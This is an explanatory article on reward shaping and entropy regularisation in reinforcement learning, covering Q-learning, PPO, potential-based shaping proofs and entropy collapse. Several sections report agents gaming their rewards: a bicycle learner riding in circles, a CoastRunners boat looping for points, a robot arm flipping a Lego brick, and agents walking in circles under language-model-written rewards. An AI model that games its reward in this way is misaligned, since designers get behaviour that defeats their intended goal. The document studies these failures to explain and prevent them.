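# Reward shaping and entropy regularisation as sources of instability in reinforcement learning

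## What reward shaping, entropy and instability mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, control robots and improve language models. The designer states the goal through the reward, but a reward that describes the goal exactly often arrives so rarely that the program learns almost nothing from it. Two common remedies are reward shaping and entropy regularisation. Reward shaping guides learning by adding extra reward to the task reward, which defines what the designer wants done. Entropy regularisation rewards the program for acting randomly, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Both remedies change what the program optimises, and both have made training succeed in some cases and fail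 in others.

### A corridor with one reward

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells. The leftmost cell is a pit, the rightmost is the goal, and entering either one ends the attempt, called an episode. Cells A, B and C lie between them, from left to right. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Murphy (2024) works through the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning*, with a vertical corridor.

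The robot's cell is the state, and a move left or right is the action. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor, γ, here 0.9. A value estimate is the learner's prediction of the return from a state or from an action in a state. The second kind is called a Q-value. Under the best policy, which always moves right, the Q-value of moving right is 1 in C, 0.9 in B and 0.81 in A. If γ were 1, moving left from B would be worth the same as moving right, because the robot could always turn round and reach the goal later.

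The learner starts without these numbers. One common method, Q-learning, corrects an estimate after every step by comparing it with what came next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η is the step size. The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. It contains the learner's own estimate for the next state, so the learner updates one estimate partly from another, which is called bootstrapping. In Murphy's worked run, every estimate starts at 0 and η is 1. In the first episode the robot wanders and receives a reward only on its last step, from C into the goal, so only the value of moving right in C changes, from 0 to 1. In the second episode, the target for the step from B to C uses that estimate of 1, and B's value becomes 0.9. In the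 third, A's value becomes 0.81.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After the robot runs an episode, the method shifts the network's weights to make the actions it took more probable, in proportion to the return that followed them. Most versions first subtract a value estimate from the return. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour from the same state. If the policy chooses left or right with equal probability in every state, moving right from B is worth 0.603 and being in B is worth 0.378, so moving right has an advantage of 0.225 and moving left one of −0.225. The update therefore makes moving right more probable and moving left less probable.

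Such an update is trustworthy only near the policy that gathered the data, and repeated updates on one batch can carry the policy much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a cheap restraint and named the method PPO. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

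min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If the old policy moved right in B with probability 0.5, and the advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once that probability reaches 0.6. Nothing forbids the policy from going further. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) puts it, clipping limits the incentive and not the ratio itself, and because all states share one network, an update on behalf of A can still move the probabilities in B. It helps a great deal all the same. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though a single task accounts for the score falling below zero.

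### Why designers add to the task reward

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that it is the same at almost every step and changes only on success or failure. A coin-tossing robot that starts in A reaches the goal in one episode out of four. If the corridor has 101 cells and the robot again starts next to the pit, it succeeds in only one episode out of a hundred. The other ninety-nine episodes all have a return of 0, and a plain policy gradient learns nothing from them because it scales its update by the return. Q-learning that starts from zero also learns nothing before the first success, because every target is 0, and after that the value still has to travel back through the corridor. Success can be much rarer in other tasks. If it takes one exact sequence of twenty two-way choices, random guessing finds it about once in a million attempts.

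Shaping fills the silence with payments for apparent progress. Suppose the designer pays the robot a bonus for every step to the right. Even a failed episode now carries information, and the robot can learn which way to go long before it first sees the goal. But the bonus also enters the sums that decide which policy is best. With a bonus of 0.1, finishing from C is worth 1.1, while shuttling between C and B for ever is worth 0.47, so the best policy still finishes. Raise the bonus to 0.3 and finishing is worth 1.3, shuttling 1.42. The best policy now never reaches the goal. (Potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward is the discounted change in a score given to each state, closes this loophole by charging for the step back.)

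Entropy regularisation gives a policy a bonus for acting randomly. Much of its appeal is that the designer doesn't need to know which behaviour leads to progress. A policy that becomes nearly certain too early stops collecting evidence about the actions it has dropped, and the bonus delays this. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the bonus gives the learning problem a single best policy, while the problem without it may have several.

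### Entropy and the two places it can enter

Policy entropy measures how random the choice of action is in a given state. For a policy that picks action a with probability p(a), it is

H = − Σ p(a) log p(a)

with the sum over all actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two equally likely actions give 0.69 nats, a 99-to-1 choice gives 0.056, and a certain choice gives 0. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a motor, a probability density replaces the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum, and entropy can then be negative: a uniform choice over an interval of length 2 has an entropy of 0.69, but over an interval of length one half it has −0.69. A payment for entropy can therefore turn into a charge.

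An entropy bonus is any term that encourages the policy to be random, and the temperature, α, sets how much that randomness counts relative to reward. The bonus can enter the algorithm in two places, with quite different effects.

The entropy bonus can be added to the policy update alone, as an entropy loss term. The full PPO objective does this by taking the clipped term, subtracting an error term for the value estimates, and adding a coefficient times the entropy. The value estimates still predict only the task reward, and the bonus keeps the policy from favouring the highest-valued action too strongly. In C, for example, moving right is worth 1 and moving left 0.81. If those values stay fixed, the policy that maximises expected value plus α times entropy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). At a temperature α of 0.01 the robot almost always moves right, at 0.1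 it does so 87 per cent of the time, and at 1 only 55 per cent.

The designer can instead add α times the entropy to the reward itself, which is called an entropy reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control, does this. The value estimates then include future entropy, so an action can get a high estimate because it leads to states where the policy will act randomly. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) make the same distinction in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, calling the loss term an "entropy cost". They point out that the loss term regularises the policy in a state without differentiating between the actions there, whereas an entropy reward can favour one action over another. In that respect, an entropy reward is a kind of reward shaping.

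*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) compared the two versions, which it called "naive" (entropy as a loss term) and "proper" (entropy as a reward), on Atari video games at a temperature of 0.01. The proper version did as well as the naive one, or possibly better. Yu and colleagues regard that result, from six games, as not very conclusive. A small temperature also leaves little room for a difference. Entropy over k discrete actions never exceeds log k, so at temperature α the discounted sum of entropy rewards is at most α log k / (1 − γ). The policy that is optimal with the entropy reward can lose no more task reward than that. In the corridor, this limit is 0.07 at a temperature of 0.01. At 0.2 it is 1.39, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal and therefore guarantees nothing.

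### Four things called instability

People who report that shaping or entropy made training "unstable" may mean any of four problems. These problems need different fixes, so later sections specify which one each experiment shows.

The bonus of 0.3 in the corridor causes misdirection, meaning that the best policy under the altered reward differs from the one the designer intended. Strictly speaking, misdirection is not instability. Training may converge smoothly, with a steadily rising reward curve, to a policy that makes the robot shuttle between B and C forever, and a more reliable optimiser would only reach that policy sooner.

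A moving target is a fault in the learning process. The learner updates its value estimates towards targets that also contain value estimates, so each correction can shift its own target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two states and a single adjustable weight, w. The first state has an estimated value of w, and the second, which follows it, has an estimated value of 2w. Every reward is 0, so the right answer is w = 0. If the learner updates only the first state, with γ at 0.9, its target is 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8w, which is further from zero than w is. Each update moves w towards the target, which then moves further from zero as well, so any starting weight other than zero grows without limit in magnitude. An entropy reward can also move the target, because the target then includes an entropy term that changes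 whenever the policy does.

Noise is the most ordinary of the four. Learners estimate their updates from sampled episodes, so one run may reach the goal in its second episode while another, identical except for the seed of its random number generator, needs fifty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warned that averaging a handful of runs does not always help. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts a demonstration that ten runs of one algorithm with the same settings, split into two groups of five, can produce average learning curves that seem to come from two different algorithms. Every paper in the survey behind that demonstration had used five seeds or fewer. A reported benefit or harm from an entropy bonus deserves some suspicion if it rests on five runs.

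The last sense concerns entropy itself. Entropy collapse is a loss of randomness so early that the learner stops finding better behaviour, while entropy explosion is a growth of randomness until the policy's output is noise. Entropy has to fall for a learner to succeed in the corridor, where the best policy has zero entropy, but the fall does damage if it happens before the search is over. Reward makes successful actions more probable, so the learner has fewer chances to discover others, and the policy becomes still more concentrated. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recorded this loop in a language model trained to run searches. The model's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and it stopped exploring. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports the opposite failure in language-model training, where entropy rose sharply as reward collapsed.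 *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that existing treatments for collapse can cause an explosion.

This evidence does not establish that shaping or entropy regularisation caused a particular run to fail, because neural-network learners can fail without either. The combination known to cause divergence is a network that generalises across states, bootstrapping, and off-policy learning, meaning learning about one policy from data that another policy gathered. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that on-policy learning can diverge as well. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, in a set-up where no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, the estimates exceeded 100 at some point in 61 per cent of runs. Estimates often rose above a million before returning to plausible levels, and none grew without bound. Computing targets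 with a separate, slowly updated copy of the network made estimates above 100 much rarer. The PPO runs that averaged −0.39 without clipping also had no entropy bonus. To attribute a failure to an added term, an experimenter therefore has to train the same learner with and without it, over enough seeds to distinguish the difference from noise.

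## Early failures of shaped rewards and the potential-based repair, 1998 to 2003

The term "shaping" comes from experimental psychology. B. F. Skinner taught rats to press a lever by rewarding any movement towards it, because a rat might otherwise take very long to press it by accident. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) traces the practice in reinforcement learning back to this work of the 1930s. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) describes shaping as rewarding actions that bring the animal closer to the lever and penalising those that do nothing or move it away. The best-known early failure in reinforcement learning came from using the rewards without the penalties.

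An animal trainer can also adjust the reward as the animal learns, which a programmer usually cannot do. In the university lecture *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for entering the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally only for bringing them. A dog that ran in and out of the closet for treats would soon stop getting any. Parr doubts that it is practical to keep adjusting a reward this way for an algorithm. The designer typically writes the bonus once, and the program then collects it over thousands of episodes with nobody watching.

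### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next instead of the value of the best available action. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

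If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, the learner can keep collecting it by riding in circles. Far from the goal, one lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it about 40 metres back. The learner is rewarded for the first half of the lap, loses nothing on the second, and can then repeat it. Riding straight to the goal earns the reward for each metre only once. This is misdirection in the sense of the previous section. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved both problems, and Randløv went on to alter the physics of the task in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000).

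The evidence for the circles is anecdotal, but Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a small scale and measured its effect. Their learner starts in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and receives a reward only at the bottom right corner. The naive bonus adds 1 for every move right or down and subtracts nothing for moves left or up. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the learner with this bonus took more and more steps to reach the goal, while the learner without it improved. With their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left forever yields a total bonus of about 50, while the direct route yields a little over 30, plus the reward at the goal. The learner was getting better at collecting the reward it was given, though someone who saw only the curve of steps per episode might call the run unstable.

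*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reported a second case, later retold in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024). The designers of a soccer-playing robot rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Touching the ball was sensible to encourage, but the robot could break contact without penalty and then earn the reward again.

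The bonus could be made smaller, but Parr remarks that the right balance is hard to find. The corridor from the previous section shows one reason. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a bonus for each step to the right does no harm until it exceeds about 0.27. With γ at 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02, because less discounting makes an endless series of small bonuses worth more. Without discounting, any positive bonus is too large. Computing these limits requires already knowing the best policy, which would make shaping unnecessary.

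### A loop that pays, and how to stop it paying

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to four places in a row, followed by a goal. Each step between neighbouring places gives a reward of −1, the last step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, except the last. A step forward now gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back still gives −1, so a loop of one step forward and one back gains 1. Going straight from the first place to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Adding one loop raises the total to 107, and adding a thousand raises it to 1,106, so the learner can always earn more by looping again before it reaches the goal.

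The potential-based repair gives each place a score, called its potential: 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places, and 9 for the goal. The extra reward for a step is the change in potential. A step forward brings 2 as before, but a step back now brings −1 − 3 = −4, so the loop nets −2, the same as two steps under the task reward alone. The straight ride still collects 106, against 97 without shaping, and the difference of 9 is the rise in potential from start to goal. Every route between those two places gains the same 9, so a detour can't add to the shaping reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a topography laid over the states. On such a surface, a walk that returns to its starting point has no net change in height.

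### Why the best policy survives

With a discount factor γ, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

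The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which the Q-values of an optimal policy, written Q*, must satisfy:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

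The second γΦ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it is the same for every next action. Write Q̂ for Q* − Φ, and the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal Q-values of the shaped task. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action that was best before is still best.

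We can check this in the corridor by giving cells A, B and C potentials of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the pit and the goal potentials of 0 (end states need some care, which a later section discusses). Finishing from C now returns 0.4, which is the goal's reward of 1 minus the lost potential of 0.6. Moving back and forth between C and B forever, starting from C, gives a shaping reward of −0.33 for each step back and 0.24 for each step forward, for a discounted total of −0.6. Under the task reward alone, finishing returns 1 and shuttling returns 0, so shaping lowers both returns by 0.6 and leaves the gap between them at exactly 1.

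The same subtraction works for any fixed policy. If a policy falls short of the best one by 0.01 in the original task, it also falls short by 0.01 in the shaped one. This matters in practice because learners usually stop at a policy that is only nearly optimal. Forbes and colleagues explain the result by showing that, in the discounted sum of extra rewards, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no later action can change it.

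The theorem has two conditions that are easy to miss. Without discounting, it assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop. Klassen's four places illustrate the idea but break this assumption, because a learner there can loop for ever. The γ in the formula must also be the learner's own discount factor. Parr notes that designers sometimes leave it out and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the correct extra reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so the learner also gets a small reward each time it arrives in a state with a high potential. If γ is 0.99, that reward is only a hundredth of the potential, but it again encourages the learner to linger in such states.

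### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to the abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, adding any reward without the potential-based form "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Parr states that every such reward changes the optimal policy in at least one task.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, so a bonus without the potential-based form can still work. The corridor's bonus of 0.1 isn't potential-based, and the best policy there still walks to the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues found something similar when they moved from their grid to cart-pole, a standard test in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They gave a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. Added directly to the task reward, this bonus did not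 do as badly as the one on the grid. But without the potential-based form, the designer has no guarantee before knowing how the task works. Harutyunyan and colleagues include this condition in the theorem, writing that the form is necessary "given no knowledge of the MDP dynamics", that is, of how actions lead from state to state.

A result in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) helps explain where the form comes from. In a task whose reward is always zero, every policy is optimal. An extra reward that preserves the optimal policies of every possible task must preserve them in this one, so all policies must be equally good under the extra reward alone. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that this condition is also sufficient. The bicycle's bonus fails it, because circling is better than standing still under that bonus alone.

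Suppose every policy earns the same return from an extra reward F alone, and let V(s) be that return starting from state s. Then the average of F + γV(s′) equals V(s) whichever action the learner takes. Setting Φ = −V makes the average of F equal to the average of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A designer who knows the transition probabilities could use an extra reward that has this form only on average. Without them, the designer can't compute the averages, and the safe course is to make F equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every transition.

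### Choosing a potential

The theorem permits any potential, including useless ones. Ng and colleagues suggested aiming for V*, the value of each state under the best policy, which in the corridor is 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Every step to the right then brings a total reward of exactly 0, while a step left brings −0.81 from A, −0.171 from B and −0.19 from C. The learner no longer has to wait for the reward at the goal, because each mistake is penalised immediately. A designer who had V* would already have solved the task, so the practical question is whether a rough guess is good enough.

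They tried this on two grid worlds. In the first, the learner crosses an n × n grid from one corner to the opposite one. It picks one of four directions, and the move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step costs 1 and there is no discounting. (The random moves ensure that every policy reaches the goal in the end, as the undiscounted theorem requires.) A learner heading for the goal gains about 0.8 cells per step, which suggests the potential

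Φ₀(s) = − (distance to the goal) / 0.8

with the distance counted in horizontal plus vertical cells. The effect on a single step is large. Away from the walls, a move aimed at the goal raises the potential by 1 on average, which cancels the cost of the step. A move aimed away from the goal brings −2 on average. Without shaping, either move costs 1, and the learner can tell them apart only after it has learned something about the states they lead to. Ng and colleagues also ran the experiment with half of Φ₀, in which case the two averages are −0.5 and −1.5.

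In the second world the learner has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential depends only on n, the number of flags collected, and equals −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is a rough estimate of the steps needed for the whole trip. The trip has five legs, and the 0.5 is included because the learner is, on average, halfway through the current one. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned estimate and with no shaping at all.

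Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can reduce learning time substantially. The evidence is modest, since the experiments use small grids with potentials that someone could work out by hand, but it does show that a crude estimate of V* can be useful. Parr points out that a bad estimate can slow learning and send the learner exploring in the wrong places. It still leaves the best policy unchanged, a guarantee that the designers of the bicycle's reward did not have.

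### The same learning with the reward left alone

In 2003, Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping affects Q-learning in the same way as adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. The proof compares two Q-learners that go through the same sequence of experiences. The first starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward. The second receives only the task reward, but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Every update changes both learners' Q-tables by the same amount.

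The proof is by induction. Before the first update neither table has changed, so the claim holds. Now suppose that the total changes so far, Δ(s, a), are the same in both tables. For the learner with shaping, the error in the next update (the target minus the present estimate) is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and for the learner with the altered starting values it is

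r + γ max [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), and the two lines are equal. The next update is therefore the same in both tables, as is every later one. In the corridor, the potentials are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the shaped learner's table starts at zero. On a step from B to C before any success, the shaped learner's error is its extra reward, 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24. The other learner gets no reward for the step, but its estimates start at 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, so its error is also 0.24.

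The two tables still differ by Φ(s), but the difference is the same for all actions in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. The greedy rule takes the action with the highest value, ε-greedy does the same except for occasional random moves, and softmax is the exponential rule from the previous section. Under any of these rules, the two learners choose their next action with identical probabilities. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other methods that learn from successive estimates.

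The equivalence also explains how a potential can do harm, because starting values were already known to affect exploration strongly. If they are too high, the learner finds each action it tries worse than expected and moves on to others. If they are too low, an action it has tried can look better than the untried ones, and it may keep repeating that action. Wiewiora cites earlier work by Koenig and Simmons showing that, with starting values below the true ones, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With high starting values and no randomness in the environment, the growth is only polynomial. In Ng and colleagues' first grid world every true value is negative, so a table of zeros starts above them. Shaping with Φ₀ has the same effect as lowering that table to roughly the true values, and a potential twice as large would push it well below them.

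*Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so that a designer can recommend a particular action. Shaping then lowers each action's value by that action's potential, and the learner has to add the potential back when it chooses. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that without this correction, shaping can penalise the learner for following the advice. Suppose an expert gives one recommended action a potential of 1 and every other state-action pair a potential of 0. Without discounting, taking the recommended action earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1.

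For a learner that keeps its Q-values in a table, Wiewiora recommends dropping the shaping reward and initialising the table with the potential. This gives the learner the same guidance while leaving the task reward unchanged, with no added bonus to exploit. Murphy likewise limits the equivalence to the tabular case. A program cannot fill in a table entry by entry when the states are continuous, and Wiewiora thought that shaping rewards might still help there. Neither proof establishes how potentials behave with neural networks or policy gradient methods.

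## Shaped rewards in computer games and robotics since 2016

By 2016, researchers were using neural networks to apply reinforcement learning to video games and simulated robot arms, but they still wrote the rewards by hand. Failures like that of the circling bicycle soon reappeared in new forms, although a heavily shaped reward also produced one of the field's best-known successes.

### A boat race and a Lego brick

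In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, most players assume the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on that score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

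The score comparison suggests that the reward misdirected the agent rather than making its training unstable. Unstable training should have led to a low score, but the agent beat people on the measure it was trained to maximise. OpenAI did not publish a learning curve, so we can't tell how smoothly the agent reached that score.

It is less clear that CoastRunners was a case of shaping. DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. But OpenAI added nothing to the game. It used the game's own score, assuming this would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The distinction affects how the problem can be fixed. A designer who removes a shaping bonus still has the task reward, but removing the points from CoastRunners would leave no reward until someone wrote one for finishing.

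Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. Instead of stacking the red brick, the arm turned it upside down, which is much easier and also raises that face by the height of one brick.

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) lists this example among several failures in designing the reward. The researchers had used the wrong point on the brick to calculate the bonus for grasping, and the robot learned to flip the brick. They show this in a video but give no learning curve, so the example is evidence of wrong behaviour, not of unstable training.

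Their main experiment is more informative. They trained ten agents with each of four rewards:

- A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and nothing else taught the agents nothing.
- With an added 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, agents learned to grasp, but slowly.
- A further 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick sped up grasping, but the agents did not progress beyond it.
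- The agents solved the full task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and as the held brick neared its place on the other one.

Unlike the boat, the agents that stopped at grasping could have earned more shaped reward by completing the task. An episode lasts 150 steps, so holding the brick throughout earns at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100. Popov and colleagues observed that an agent may avoid stacking because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it received the one for stacking. Such a policy is a local optimum, meaning that small changes make it worse even though a much better policy exists. Better exploration could therefore have helped these agents, but not the boat.

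### The shaped reward that won at Dota 2

The strongest counterexample is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 decisions per hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the system with PPO for ten months, mostly by having it play itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions two games to none, then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public.

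Each hero received a reward of 5 for winning. The rest of the reward came from events that human players generally consider good or bad. Destroying an enemy barracks added 6 and destroying a tower added between 2.25 and 4.5, while dying subtracted 1. Each unit of gold added 0.006, so before any adjustment about 830 gold was worth as much as winning. Killing an enemy hero subtracted 0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already brought a large reward. Team members chose these rewards at the start, using their knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes.

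The training program then adjusted the rewards in three ways. It subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's own, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. It also multiplied everything except the reward for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the time in minutes since the game began. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect more late in it, so without this factor learning would concentrate on the later stages. By minute 45, a bonus counts for only a tenth of its listed value.

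The last adjustment, called team spirit, divided rewards among teammates. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

With τ at 0.3, a hero that earned 1 while its teammates earned nothing would keep 0.76, and each teammate would get 0.06. A low τ makes it clearer which hero's actions earned the reward, while a τ of 1 rewards every hero for the success of the whole team. The designers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In a smaller test, a τ of 0 worked best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

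Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, and they state that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero that loses its gold keeps the reward for having gained it. The opponent is probably part of the reason the heroes did not collect gold for ever, the way the boat collected targets. A team that only gathers gold is likely to lose its base to one that attacks. The subtraction also helps, because two equally good teams have an expected total reward of zero however long they play.

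There is some evidence that the shaped reward did not fully track winning, although the mismatch was small compared with the boat's. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55 per cent of games against the unmodified version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, and Berner and colleagues believe that this is why training had not found the improvement.

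OpenAI also trained a Dota 2 system on winning and losing alone. On its skill scale, random play is 0, a hand-written program scores about 100 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. The system without shaping reached 155, which surprised the researchers, but it needed far more experience than the shaped one. After watching its games, they judged it less effective early on, though it had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The comparison isn't clean, because they also lengthened the time horizon for valuing future rewards from 180 seconds to an hour. The run still shows that shaping wasn't necessary for competent play, although it made learning much faster. It was a small-scale run, however, and doesn't show whether training on winning and losing alone could have produced a champion.

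Dota 2 also provides a case of instability. When Berner and colleagues retrained the system from scratch, one item, the Divine Rapier, could send the agents into a feedback loop in which both their reward and their skill fell. This was instability rather than misdirection, since misdirected agents would have gained reward while losing skill. When the item was banned, skill kept improving. Heroes drop the Rapier when they die, and either team can pick it up. Berner and colleagues suspect that this made rewards too variable for the learner to estimate values reliably. They had not seen the problem in the original run, where they added the item only after raising team spirit to 1.

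### Reward functions written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine grid worlds and four simulated robots, mostly with ten random seeds per condition. In a typical grid world, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it receives the task reward only at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python function that added rewards along the way, and PPO trained the agent on the result. In some conditions the model wrote the function once, while in others it could revise the function up to three times after short trial runs.

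The table gives the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training for five of the grid worlds.

| Task | No shaping | Model, one attempt | Model, with revisions | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

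Shaping helped most on tasks that had clear intermediate steps and that the learner almost never solved without it. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent mainly has to find a route, every kind of shaping in the table did worse than no shaping.

One of the most damaging errors was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, accumulated a high reward and succeeded in only about 5 per cent of episodes. Repeated bonuses like this favour long episodes because the bonuses stop when the agent reaches the goal. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 on every step has a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 if it never stops. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. An agent standing next to the goal would get slightly more, 1.01, by taking another 70 forward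 steps elsewhere, even if the episode then ended in failure. Turning gives no bonus, so an agent that walks in circles needs somewhat longer. A one-time bonus for picking up the key can't accumulate in this way, though it may still change which route the agent takes.

With one attempt at the reward function, results on DoorKey-8×8 had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across runs. To find the source of this variation, Wang and colleagues trained every combination of five reward functions and five training seeds. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variance, with an interval from 66 to 100, and the training seed for none. PPO was reliably learning whatever each function rewarded, although the spread in results could easily pass for unstable training. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, however, the reward function accounted for only about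 7 per cent of the variance, though the intervals there are very wide.

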